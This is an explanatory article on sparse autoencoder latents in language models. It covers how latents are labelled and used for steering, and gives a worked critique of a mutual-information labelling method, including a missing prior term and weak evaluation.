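# Labelling sparse autoencoder latents with mutual information, and using the labels to classify and steer language models

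## What is a sparse autoencoder latent, and what does it mean to label it or steer with it?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns to represent the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few parts from a very large set. Each part is called a latent, or in many papers a "feature". Researchers hope that a latent will stand for something a person can name, such as a bridge, a sad mood or a bug in a program, and the name they give it is its label. They could use a latent with a good label to detect whether a text touches on a concept, or to steer the model, which means changing what it writes by editing its internal activity while it runs. Some methods for labelling latents, and for finding the right one among thousands, use mutual information, a quantity from information theory.

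### The residual stream and its neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. At each token position, it keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream. Each layer of the network reads this vector and adds its output to it. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the residual stream as a direct path from the model's input to its output. In most work on latents, researchers analyze and edit the residual stream.

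Individual numbers in the vector mean little, and for a long time the same seemed true of neurons, the units inside each layer that compute what the layer adds. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) mentions a neuron that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The standard explanation is superposition. A space with a thousand dimensions has only a thousand mutually perpendicular directions but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular, so a model can give each concept its own direction, with some interference, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. If that is right and only a few concepts are present at any token, a method that looks for sparse combinations of directions should recover those directions.

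Several researchers disputed this view of neurons in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs. In October, Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative range of a neuron) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that a judge model given written descriptions of neurons could tell passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy, though they grant that some neurons mix meanings. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. The dispute matters more for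 whether anyone needs an SAE than for how labels work, because a neuron, like a latent, adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

### Encoder, decoder and objective

Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the residual stream vector at one token. The encoder turns it into one number per latent:

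$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ are weights that the SAE learns, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The value $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, and the latent "fires" when it is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, the thing it contributes whenever it fires. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small on average:

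$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert_2$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises latent activity, which pushes the SAE to use few latents at a time. The constant $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), from the AI company Anthropic, uses this version. The penalty includes the length of $\mathbf{d}_i$ because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening every $\mathbf{d}_i$ to match, without becoming any sparser.

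Later designs produce sparsity differently. A Top-K SAE keeps the K largest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero, so it doesn't need a penalty that lowers all activations. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold $\theta_i$ for each latent, leaves values that reach the threshold unchanged, and sets lower values to zero.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired on a given token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The remainder, $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, is called the reconstruction error. More latents went unused as the SAEs grew, and about 65% of those in the largest SAE never fired over a sample of ten million tokens.

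### Two ways to read a latent

Training doesn't give a latent a name. To label one, researchers usually run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the latent fires most strongly, and have a person or a language model write a label that summarizes what those passages have in common.

Labelling a latent correctly can take some care. One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet fired on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in a Python function, which suggests a label like "typos". Templeton and colleagues then tried the same misspelling in other contexts, and the latent fired in C and Scheme but not in ordinary English. It also fired on division by zero and on calls with invalid input. They settled on the label "errors in code".

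To check labels in bulk, researchers use a language model as a judge, which grades texts on a written scale. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade roughly 1,000 activations for each of four latents on a scale from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). The strongest activations matched their labels very well, but weaker ones matched less well. For example, the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and the one for transit infrastructure fired weakly on mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use. The four latents were hand-picked for having simple meanings, so the grades don't show how well labels fit latents in general. The grades also measure only how often the concept is present when the latent fires. Templeton and colleagues found it much harder to measure how often the latent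 fires when the concept is present. Researchers have since also used judges to grade the text that a steered model writes, for example in the benchmark AxBench.

The logit lens is a second way of reading a latent, and it needs no text at all. A language model ends by comparing the final residual stream vector with an output embedding for every token in its vocabulary; the larger the dot product, the likelier the token. The lens applies the same comparison directly to the decoder direction. In the form that Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, use, the score of token $v$ for latent $i$ is

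$$\ell_i(v) = \mathbf{u}_v \cdot \mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{d}_i)$$

where $\mathbf{u}_v$ is the output embedding of the token and LN is the rescaling step that the model applies before its last comparison. The tokens with the highest scores serve as the label. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents, lists "liness", "cleaner", "ashore", "linen" and "clean" at the top for one latent in layer 8 of a model. Most people would write "clean" and wonder about "ashore". The same latent fires on 0.026% of tokens, about one in 3,800.

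Top-activating text shows which inputs activate a latent, while the logit lens shows which tokens its decoder direction would favour if that direction went straight to the output. Because the lens ignores anything the layers in between might do with the direction, researchers have long distrusted it in early layers. However, Arad and colleagues found coherent token lists for many latents even in the first two layers of the models they studied.

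### Three edits

Steering with a latent means changing $\mathbf{x}$ along the latent's decoder direction and letting the rest of the model run on the result. The simplest edit adds a multiple of the direction:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The number $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A second edit clamps the latent, which means forcing its activation to a chosen value $c$ whatever the text. Templeton and colleagues, and Jørgensen and Hansen after them, encode $\mathbf{x}$, overwrite $z_i$ with $c$, decode, and add the reconstruction error back in. All the other latents keep their values, so the result simplifies:

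$$\mathbf{x}' = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + (c - z_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} + (c - z_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Clamping therefore adds the decoder direction with a strength that depends on the token. If a latent's activation is 2 and the clamp value is 30, the edit adds 28 times the decoder direction; if the activation is 0, it adds 30 times. This edit keeps the SAE's reconstruction error. Arad and colleagues instead raise the latent's activation and pass on only the decoder's output, so their edit also deletes whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, and some of the change in the model's text may come from that loss.

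The third edit, ablation, removes a latent. Setting $c = 0$ gives $\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$, though some researchers set the latent to its average value instead. People use ablation more to find out what a latent was doing than to steer. If the model's prediction barely changes without the latent, the latent was not contributing much to that prediction.

Steering strengths are hard to compare across papers. Templeton and colleagues express them as multiples of the latent's largest observed activation in the SAE's training data, while Jørgensen and Hansen use raw values from 100 to 575.

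In the best-known demonstration, from May 2024, Templeton and colleagues clamped Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum activation at every token position. When asked about its physical form, the model would normally answer that it is an AI model and has none, but Anthropic reported that the clamped model said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic put the altered model online for 24 hours. *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic's announcement, gives more examples. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge.

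Steering with latents is harder than the example made it look. The label came only from contexts in which the latent fires, and it happened to predict the latent's effect in contexts where it normally doesn't fire. The steering strength also needed tuning. Interesting results usually required values outside the latent's natural range, and at around a hundred times the maximum the model tended to repeat one token endlessly.

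### Entropy, mutual information and probes

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is. For a variable $Y$ that takes the value $y$ with probability $p(y)$,

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and a fair coin has an entropy of exactly one bit; natural logarithms give nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. Conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains, on average, for someone who knows $X$. Mutual information is the difference:

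$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero when $X$ and $Y$ are independent. It is symmetric, so $X$ gives as much information about $Y$ as $Y$ does about $X$.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 texts are about baseball, and that a latent fires on 400 of those and on 100 of the others. Without the latent, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a text is about baseball. The chance that it is about baseball is 80% if the latent fired and 20% if it did not. In both cases the remaining uncertainty is 0.72 bits, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits. A latent that fired on 100 of the baseball texts and 400 of the others would have the same mutual information, because mutual information does not distinguish positive from negative associations. It also does not show that one variable causes the other.

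Papers on latents use the term "mutual information" for two different scores. The first comes from the model's weights over a vocabulary and is used to choose words for a latent. The second comes from counts of how often a latent fires on texts that people have already labelled, as in the baseball example.

Labelled text also makes it possible to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations, or its latents, as input. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a simple method, which is to record the activations while the model processes text about cats in various contexts, average them, and treat the result as the "cat" direction. A linear probe then classifies an input $\mathbf{x}$ as positive when $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b$ exceeds a threshold. The encoder of an SAE has the same form, so Jørgensen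 and Hansen treat an SAE as a large set of linear probes whose labels are not yet known.

### Detecting and causing

A latent's encoder determines when it fires, and its decoder determines what it adds to the model's activations. Training links the two only through the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent could in principle respond reliably to something yet have no function. To test this, they ablated each active latent on two short prompts. Across both, the correlation between how strongly a latent fired and how much its removal changed the prediction was only 0.12. One prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The latent for his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, ranked 70th by activation but was among the five whose removal most weakened the correct answer, Sacramento. Two prompts are limited evidence, and Templeton and colleagues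 call the Kobe Bryant prompt somewhat cherry-picked.

Neurons show a similar gap. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" in two unrelated settings: a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The name does not appear in the machine-written description of what makes the neuron fire. Detecting a topic and changing the model's output require different information about a neuron or latent, and it is an open question how often a single label for a latent can serve both purposes.

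## How does the mutual-information method choose words for a latent?

Most labels for latents summarize the passages on which a latent fires most strongly. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders*, argued that such labels often describe common phrases rather than topics. They proposed using a score based on mutual information to choose words from a fixed vocabulary, and in their experiments they chose ten words for each latent. For one latent in the open model Mistral-7B-Instruct, the method chose "flower", "hybrid", "border", "composition", "popular", "origin", "habits", "commonly", "divide" and "fit". A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, then condensed the list into the label "Botanical classification and gardening practices".

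The method computes the score entirely from weights, using the SAE's learned directions and the model's output embeddings. The argument for this score depends on a theory of why the usual labels go wrong, and that theory has weaknesses. The printed formula is also missing a term. As written, it gives higher scores to words that have almost nothing to do with the latent, but restoring the term fixes this.

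### A text with one drifting topic

The theory starts from a simple model of how text comes about. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues (2015), in *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings*, described text as a process driven by a "discourse vector", whose coordinates represent what the text is about. Before each word, the vector takes a small random step. The process then draws a word, and words whose own vectors point in a similar direction are likelier. Write $\mathbf{c}_n$ for the discourse vector at word $n$, $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_n$ for the step, and $\mathbf{v}_w$ for the vector of word $w$:

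$$\mathbf{c}_n = \mathbf{c}_{n-1} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}_n, \qquad p(x_n \mid \mathbf{c}_n) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{v}_{x_n}\cdot\mathbf{c}_n)}{\sum_{w}\exp(\mathbf{v}_w\cdot\mathbf{c}_n)}$$

The discourse vector at any point is therefore the starting topic $\mathbf{c}_0$ plus all the steps so far. Substituting that into the probability of a text $X$ of $N$ words, and taking logarithms, gives

$$\log p(X) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{v}_{x_n}\cdot\mathbf{c}_0 + \sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\mathbf{v}_{x_n}\cdot\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_m - \sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\lVert\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_n\rVert^2}{2\sigma} + \text{normalising terms}$$

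where $\sigma$ is the variance of a step. Wu and colleagues interpret the first sum as the topic, which all the words share, and the second as "linguistic patterns", meaning the local wording at each token. A text then has one topic and $N$ wording patterns. Their training prompts averaged 178 tokens, so wording would outnumber topics by about 178 to one.

An SAE's training loss treats each token separately and does not encourage the SAE to separate what tokens share from what is specific to each. Wu and colleagues conclude that a single latent may store both topic and wording, and that the more common wording dominates the passages that activate the latent most strongly. They call this frequency bias. In one of their examples, a latent's top passages all end in "again", and GPT-4o-mini summarized the latent as repetition of that word.

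Wu and colleagues derived frequency bias from an assumed model of text and did not measure it on latents. They did not count how many latents follow topics and how many follow wording, or show that a latent with a repetitive label also responds to a topic the label misses. The latent that fires on "again" may simply represent that word, in which case its repetitive label is correct.

Even the assumed model supports the argument less than it seems to. In Sanjeev Arora and colleagues' version, the steps are changes of topic, and nothing in the model represents grammar or phrasing. *Understanding Composition of Word Embeddings via Tensor Decomposition* (2019) added syntax by introducing a new, "syntactic" version of the model. The steps are also not local, because the first one moves the discourse vector permanently and so affects the second word and every word after it. Wu and colleagues' printed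 equation multiplies each step only by the word at the same position, which makes the steps seem more local than they are. This looks like an indexing error. They also cite *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016), which uses a variant with one discourse vector for a whole window of words, so there are no steps within a window that could count as wording.

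The ratio of 178 to one counts variables in the equation, but an SAE's input is activations, one token at a time. In this model, the starting topic influences every token. Judging by the equation alone, the topic would therefore affect the SAE's input as often as the wording does.

A simpler version of the argument, which needs no model of text, holds up better. A phrase such as "Provide step" occurs in instructions on every subject, so if a latent responds even partly to that phrase, near-copies of it can fill the top of a ranked list of passages and push out more informative ones. This is an empirical claim that one could check for each latent, for instance by looking at weaker activations as well as the strongest ones.

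### From mutual information to a score for each word

Wu and colleagues replace the corpus with a vocabulary. Each word appears in the vocabulary once, however often people use it, so one phrase can't take up the whole label. But a list of separate words can't express a phrase or a condition. Claude 3 Sonnet's latent for errors in code, which ignored typos in ordinary English, would be hard to describe this way.

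They then look for the set $S$ of $M$ words that gives the most information about the knowledge $C$ that the latent encodes (in the experiments, $M$ is 10):

$$\underset{|S|=M}{\arg\max}\; I(S;C) = \underset{|S|=M}{\arg\min}\; H(C \mid S)$$

The two sides are supposed to be equal because $I(S;C) = H(C) - H(C \mid S)$, and $H(C)$ doesn't depend on the choice of words. Expanding the conditional entropy gives

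$$-H(C \mid S) = \sum_{\mathbf{c}}\sum_{w\in S} p(\mathbf{c})\,p(w \mid \mathbf{c})\log p(\mathbf{c} \mid w)$$

Here $\mathbf{c}$ runs over every vector that could express the knowledge. To avoid that sum, Wu and colleagues assume that there is one vector per piece of knowledge: the latent's own direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ has a probability of about 1, and every other vector has a probability of about 0. The outer sum then collapses to one term, which leaves the printed formula:

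$$\mathrm{score}_i(S) = \sum_{w\in S} p(w \mid i)\log p(i \mid w)$$

The first factor, $p(w \mid i)$, is the probability of the word given the latent. The second contains $p(i \mid w)$, the probability of the latent given the word. A good word should score high on both factors, because it should be likely given the latent and also distinguish that latent from others.

Each word contributes its own term to the sum, so the method can score each word separately and keep the ten best, without searching through combinations of words. But this also means a word's score isn't lowered when it largely repeats another word. One published list contains "detect", "detective", "detected" and "detection", and a reader probably learns little more from all four than from any one of them.

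The one-vector assumption, that each latent ideally encodes a unique piece of knowledge, fits badly with Wu and colleagues' earlier argument that a latent may mix topic with wording. Taken literally, it also removes the uncertainty that mutual information is meant to measure. If $C$ is certain to be $\mathbf{d}_i$, its entropy is zero, and no word can provide information about it. The formula makes more sense if the uncertainty is about which of the SAE's latents a word goes with. The score is then one latent's share of the mutual information between latents and words, and Wu and colleagues' estimates fit this reading.

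### Two estimates from the same dot products

Both probabilities come from the dot product between a word's output embedding $\mathbf{u}_w$ and the latent's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$. A softmax turns a list of numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each number and dividing by the total. Wu and colleagues apply it once over all the words in the vocabulary and once over all the latents:

$$p(w \mid i) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{u}_w\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)}{\sum_{w'}\exp(\mathbf{u}_{w'}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)}, \qquad p(i \mid w) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{u}_w\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\mathbf{u}_w\cdot\mathbf{d}_j)}$$

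Their SAE has 65,536 latents, so each word's probability is divided among 65,536 candidates in the second formula.

The softmax over words adds little to the logit lens, because for a given latent it ranks words in the same order as their dot products. The softmax over latents is the new part. Some words have embeddings with a large dot product with almost every latent, so the logit lens ranks them high even though they don't help tell latents apart. One possible reason such words exist comes from a model by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, in which the logarithm of a word's frequency grows with the squared length of its vector. Longer vectors produce larger dot products, positive or negative. Output embeddings in a language model need not follow the same rule.

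Neither estimate uses counts from data. A value of 0.4 for $p(\text{flower} \mid i)$ doesn't mean that "flower" appears in 40% of the passages where the latent fires, or that the model writes "flower" 40% of the time when someone amplifies the latent. The calculation doesn't account for how often or how strongly the latent fires.

Estimating information from dot products has some theoretical precedent. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues showed that, in an assumed model of text, the dot product of two word vectors divided by the number of dimensions approximates the words' pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. But this result concerns pairs of words. Wu and colleagues don't show that anything similar holds between an output embedding and a direction from layer 8 of a 32-layer network, where they ran their main experiments.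 Their method shares this limitation with the logit lens.

### Five words and three latents

To illustrate the score, suppose an SAE has three latents, A, B and C, and the vocabulary has five words. The table gives the dot products, the two estimates for latent A, and two versions of the score in nats.

| Word | Dot product with A, B, C | p(word given A) | p(A given word) | Printed score | Score with the prior restored |
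|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flower | 3, 0, 0 | 0.414 | 0.909 | −0.039 | 0.415 |
| garden | 2, 0, 0 | 0.152 | 0.787 | −0.036 | 0.131 |
| the | 3, 3, 3 | 0.414 | 0.333 | −0.454 | 0 |
| tax | 0, 1, 2 | 0.021 | 0.090 | −0.050 | −0.027 |
| zebra | −5, 0, 0 | 0.0001 | 0.003 | −0.0008 | −0.0006 |

The logit lens can't separate "flower" from "the" as labels for latent A, because both have a dot product of 3. The softmax over latents separates them, as Wu and colleagues intended. Latent A has a probability of 91% given "flower", but only one third given "the". B and C also have a probability of one third given "the", so that word gives no reason to prefer any latent.

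The printed score correctly puts "the" at the bottom, but it puts "zebra" at the top, even though "zebra" has the lowest dot product with latent A of the five words and is the worst candidate for its label. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so every term in the sum is zero or negative, and the highest possible score is zero. A word can score close to zero either by pointing almost exclusively to latent A, which brings the logarithm close to zero, or by having almost no probability given latent A, which brings the whole product close to zero whatever the logarithm is. "Zebra" scores high for the second reason.

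The printed formula also ranks "garden" above "flower", although "flower" is better on both estimates. When two words have the same dot products with all the other latents, the formula always gives the higher score to the word whose dot product with the latent being labelled is lower. This is because a word's term is proportional to $-u\ln(1+R/u)$, where $u$ is the exponential of the word's dot product with A and $R$ is the sum of the exponentials of its dot products with the other latents. For a fixed $R$, this expression falls as $u$ rises. In the example, $R$ is 2 for "flower", "garden" and "zebra", so the formula ranks them in the reverse of the correct order.

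The problem would be worse with a real vocabulary, which has thousands of words with almost no connection to any given latent, so words like "zebra" would get the ten best scores. If the method didn't require a fixed number of words, the best label under the printed formula would be an empty list.

### The missing prior

The error goes back to the first step of the derivation, where $H(C)$ dropped out as a constant. For one latent, the contribution to mutual information should be

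$$\sum_{w} p(w \mid i)\log\frac{p(i \mid w)}{p(i)} = \sum_{w} p(w \mid i)\log p(i \mid w) - \log p(i)\sum_{w} p(w \mid i)$$

The prior $p(i)$ is the probability of the latent before anyone knows the word. When the sums run over the whole vocabulary, the probabilities $p(w \mid i)$ add up to 1, so the last term is $-\log p(i)$. This term is constant and can safely be left out.

When the sums cover only a chosen subset of words, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the total depends on which words are chosen. For latent A, "flower" and "garden" together have a probability of 0.57, while "tax" and "zebra" together have 0.02. With three equally likely latents, $-\log p(i)$ is 1.10 nats, so the last term contributes 0.62 nats for the first pair and 0.02 for the second. Leaving it out removes the reward for choosing words that the latent makes likely.

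With the prior restored, a word's score is $p(w \mid i)\log[p(i \mid w)/p(i)]$. A word scores above zero only if it raises the latent's probability above the prior. For latent A, "flower" ranks first with 0.415, "garden" second with 0.131, and "the" third with exactly zero. "Zebra" and "tax" score below zero. The final column still ranks "zebra" slightly above "tax" because a word with very low probability scores near zero, but zero is no longer the highest possible score.

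These numbers assume that the three latents are equally likely, but strictly, the two softmaxes imply a different prior. They are the two conditional distributions of a single joint distribution, in which each word-latent pair's probability is proportional to the exponential of its dot product, and latent A has a probability of 0.46. With this prior, "flower" scores 0.28 and "garden" 0.08, so they still rank first and second, while "the" falls to −0.14 and ranks last.

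Rescaling $p(w \mid i)$ so that the chosen words' probabilities add up to 1 would make the last term constant again, but it doesn't fix the method. It correctly picks "flower" as a one-word label, but its two-word label is "flower" and "zebra", which scores −0.097, compared with −0.134 for "flower" and "garden". This happens because the rescaled score is a weighted average, and "zebra" has so little weight that it barely lowers the average.

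Even the corrected score depends on the length of a latent's vector as well as its direction. If latent A's vector were twice as long but pointed the same way, the probability of A given "garden" would rise from 0.79 to 0.96. In an SAE with separate encoder and decoder weights, length can be partly arbitrary, because smaller activations can offset a longer decoder vector. This can't happen in Wu and colleagues' SAE, which uses the same vector for encoding and decoding. For another SAE, it would be sensible to scale all the decoder vectors to the same length before applying the formula.

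### The link to TF-IDF

Search engines faced a similar problem decades ago. The words that indicate what a document is about are common in it but rare elsewhere. The standard way to find them is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which multiplies a word's share of the document by $\log(N/n_w)$, where $N$ is the number of documents and $n_w$ is the number that contain the word. "Romeo" occurs in only one of Shakespeare's 37 plays, so its second factor is $\log 37$, or 1.57 in base 10. "Good" occurs in all 37, so its second factor is zero.

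TF-IDF has the same form as the corrected score, with plays in place of latents. The word's share of the play is $p(w \mid \text{play})$. Before anyone knows the word, each play has a probability of $1/N$. If all the plays that contain the word are equally likely once the word is known, each of them has a probability of $1/n_w$. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is

$$\log\frac{p(\text{play} \mid w)}{p(\text{play})} = \log\frac{1/n_w}{1/N} = \log\frac{N}{n_w}$$

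which is the second factor of TF-IDF. Akiko Aizawa, whose 2003 analysis Wu and colleagues cite, derived TF-IDF from mutual information under assumptions of this kind.

The comparison also shows the error in the printed formula. Dropping the prior is like removing $N$ from TF-IDF, which turns the second factor into $-\log n_w$. "Good" still does badly, at −1.57, but "Romeo" now gets zero. Any word that never occurs in *Romeo and Juliet* also gets zero, because its share of the play is zero, so the score no longer separates "Romeo" from words that are absent from the play.

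Wu and colleagues chose not to use TF-IDF because its assumptions about how words are distributed across documents don't hold for latents. TF-IDF counts the documents that contain a word, but every word has some dot product with every latent, so there is no equivalent count for latents. The softmax over latents is a graded substitute, since a word's probability can be concentrated on one latent or spread across thousands.

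### Which formula produced the published labels?

It isn't clear whether Wu and colleagues ran the formula they printed. They promised to release their code and data once the paper was accepted. NeurIPS has since included it in its 2025 programme, but the abstract in the NeurIPS listing omits that promise, and the listing has no link to code. The code and data don't appear to be public, and no revised version of the preprint corrects the formula.

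The published word lists don't settle the matter either. The words with the most negative dot products can share a theme, so a coherent list, such as the one that begins with "flower" and "hybrid", could in principle describe what a latent suppresses. GPT-4o-mini wrote the botanical label for that list from its ten words alone, and no one compared the label with passages on which the latent fires.

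Some of the chosen words also look less specific than those the method is meant to produce. The paper includes fewer than 30 word lists, yet "composition" appears in those for botany, music education and energy infrastructure, and "stake" appears in those for music education, jazz and energy infrastructure. Wu and colleagues may have kept the prior in their code, narrowed the vocabulary to likely words before scoring, or used the formula as it stands. Checking whether the top-ranked words have high or low dot products with their latents would help narrow down which they did, but that requires their SAE.

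## Did mutual-information labels prove better, and did they help to steer a model?

Wu and colleagues tested their labels in two ways. First, they measured how often GPT-4o-mini could find a theme in the ten words chosen for a latent. It found one for about two-thirds of latents, more than with labels from two rival methods. Second, they used the labels to find latents related to safety, then steered a model with those latents. Steering made attempts to get harmful answers from the model succeed less often, but a short reminder in the prompt worked equally well.

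### Three ways to label 65,536 latents

Wu and colleagues trained Top-K SAEs at layers 8, 16 and 24 of Mistral-7B-Instruct and used the one at layer 8 for their main experiments. At most 20 of its latents fire on any token. The text came from about 711,000 prompts in public instruction-tuning datasets, with 113 million tokens for training and another 12 million for validation.

The first comparison method, TopAct, is the usual one of labelling a latent from the passages that activate it most, here five passages of up to ten tokens each. The second, N2G (Neuron-to-Graph), starts from similar passages and masks the words that contribute little to the activation. Both methods took their passages from the validation text.

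GPT-4o-mini summarized each latent's words or passages. In a separate conversation, it judged whether those words or passages represented the summary well, answering "yes", "probably", "maybe" or "no". "Yes" and "probably" counted as success. The table gives the success rates.

| Labelling method | Latents active on validation text | All latents |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 67.4% | 67.0% |
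| TopAct | 59.2% | 23.2% |
| N2G | 38.8% | 15.1% |

The last column exaggerates the advantage of mutual information. TopAct's two rates imply that only about 39% of latents were active on the validation text, as do N2G's. Both methods need passages that activate a latent, so they automatically fail on the other 61%. Passages from the much larger training text would probably have covered more latents, but Wu and colleagues chose not to use them because SAEs tend to overfit their training text. It is fairer to compare the methods on latents that all three could label, where mutual information leads TopAct by 8 percentage points.

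The table also implies that the method gave inactive latents coherent labels almost exactly as often as active ones. The 39% of latents that were active had a success rate of 67.4%, and the overall rate was 67.0%, so the rate for the rest must have been about 66.7%. With 20 latents firing per token, 12 million tokens produce up to 240 million activations, or about 3,700 per latent on average. Some of the inactive latents may represent rare topics, but others may be dead, no longer firing on anything. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that the labels describe what latents do. Running the method on random vectors would show how often it finds a theme where there is nothing to label, but Wu and colleagues report no such control.

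### Coherent lists and correct labels

The judge compared a summary with the words GPT-4o-mini had used to write it. It had neither the text on which the latent fires nor the text the model writes when the latent is amplified, so a word list can pass this test and still be wrong about both. TopAct's passages at least come from the latent's own activations, so a coherent TopAct label is better evidence about the latent than a coherent word list.

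The instructions may also have encouraged the summarizing model to find themes in fairly loose lists of words. One worked example in the prompt condenses a list that includes "smelled", "brace", "jewelry" and "seated" into "Perception of scents and precious objects".

Some of the published lists are convincing. One consists of "detect", "security", "detective", "crime", "shadow", "detection", "criminal", "deal", "assets" and "out". Its label is "Crime detection and security measures", and most people would probably write something similar. A less convincing list consists of "construction", "variety", "manual", "design", "fit", "dinner", "brand", "craft", "lunch" and "um". GPT-4o-mini labelled it "Culinary arts and craftsmanship", although only "dinner" and "lunch" clearly concern food.

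A third list, labelled "Temporal concepts and sequences in narratives", includes "previously", "suddenly", "once", "already" and "originally". It received the judge's highest grade, and Wu and colleagues present it as an example of a discourse-level topic. But these words occur in text on any subject, so the latent could just as well respond to wording as to a topic. Conversely, some of TopAct's published labels do name topics, such as abortion rights and handmade jewelry.

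Readers often can't tell from a word list whether a latent follows a topic or a word. In *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) give the example of two latents that might both have a label about beauty, though one fires on the word itself and the other on descriptions of beautiful scenes. To distinguish such latents, they measure how widely the tokens that influence a latent's activation are spread over the preceding text. Latents with nearly identical descriptions differed greatly on this measure. Applying it to Wu and colleagues' latents would show whether those with topic labels depend on long stretches of text.

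Every vector has ten highest-scoring words, even if none of them fits it well. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASAE*, point out that a latent can be far from every token embedding and still be useful for reconstruction. They train their SAE with an extra term that pulls each latent toward its nearest token embedding, and they report how close each latent is to the token that names it. Wu and colleagues give no such score with their word lists. Their labels also depend on layer 8 representing words in the same way as the output layer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls this assumption the main limitation of reading vectors through the vocabulary.

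### Stricter tests of labels

A better test would use the label to predict when the latent fires. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and proposed a scale for rating the evidence behind a label. Selected activating passages alone count as weak evidence. Moderate evidence requires correct predictions on new texts, including texts on which the latent should not fire. Stronger evidence also requires testing near misses and showing that the label distinguishes the latent from similar ones. Wu and colleagues' word lists don't meet even the first standard, because no one compared them with activating passages.

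*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) reports a stricter test of 1,000 randomly sampled latents from each SAE. A judge saw ten passages from different documents on which each latent fires strongly. The latent passed if a single concept explained at least six of the passages and no surface pattern, such as a fixed phrase or a formatting rule, was enough to explain them. Only 17.2% of latents passed in a BatchTopK SAE, a close relative of the Top-K design, compared with 34.8% in an SAE designed to represent chunks of text instead of single tokens.

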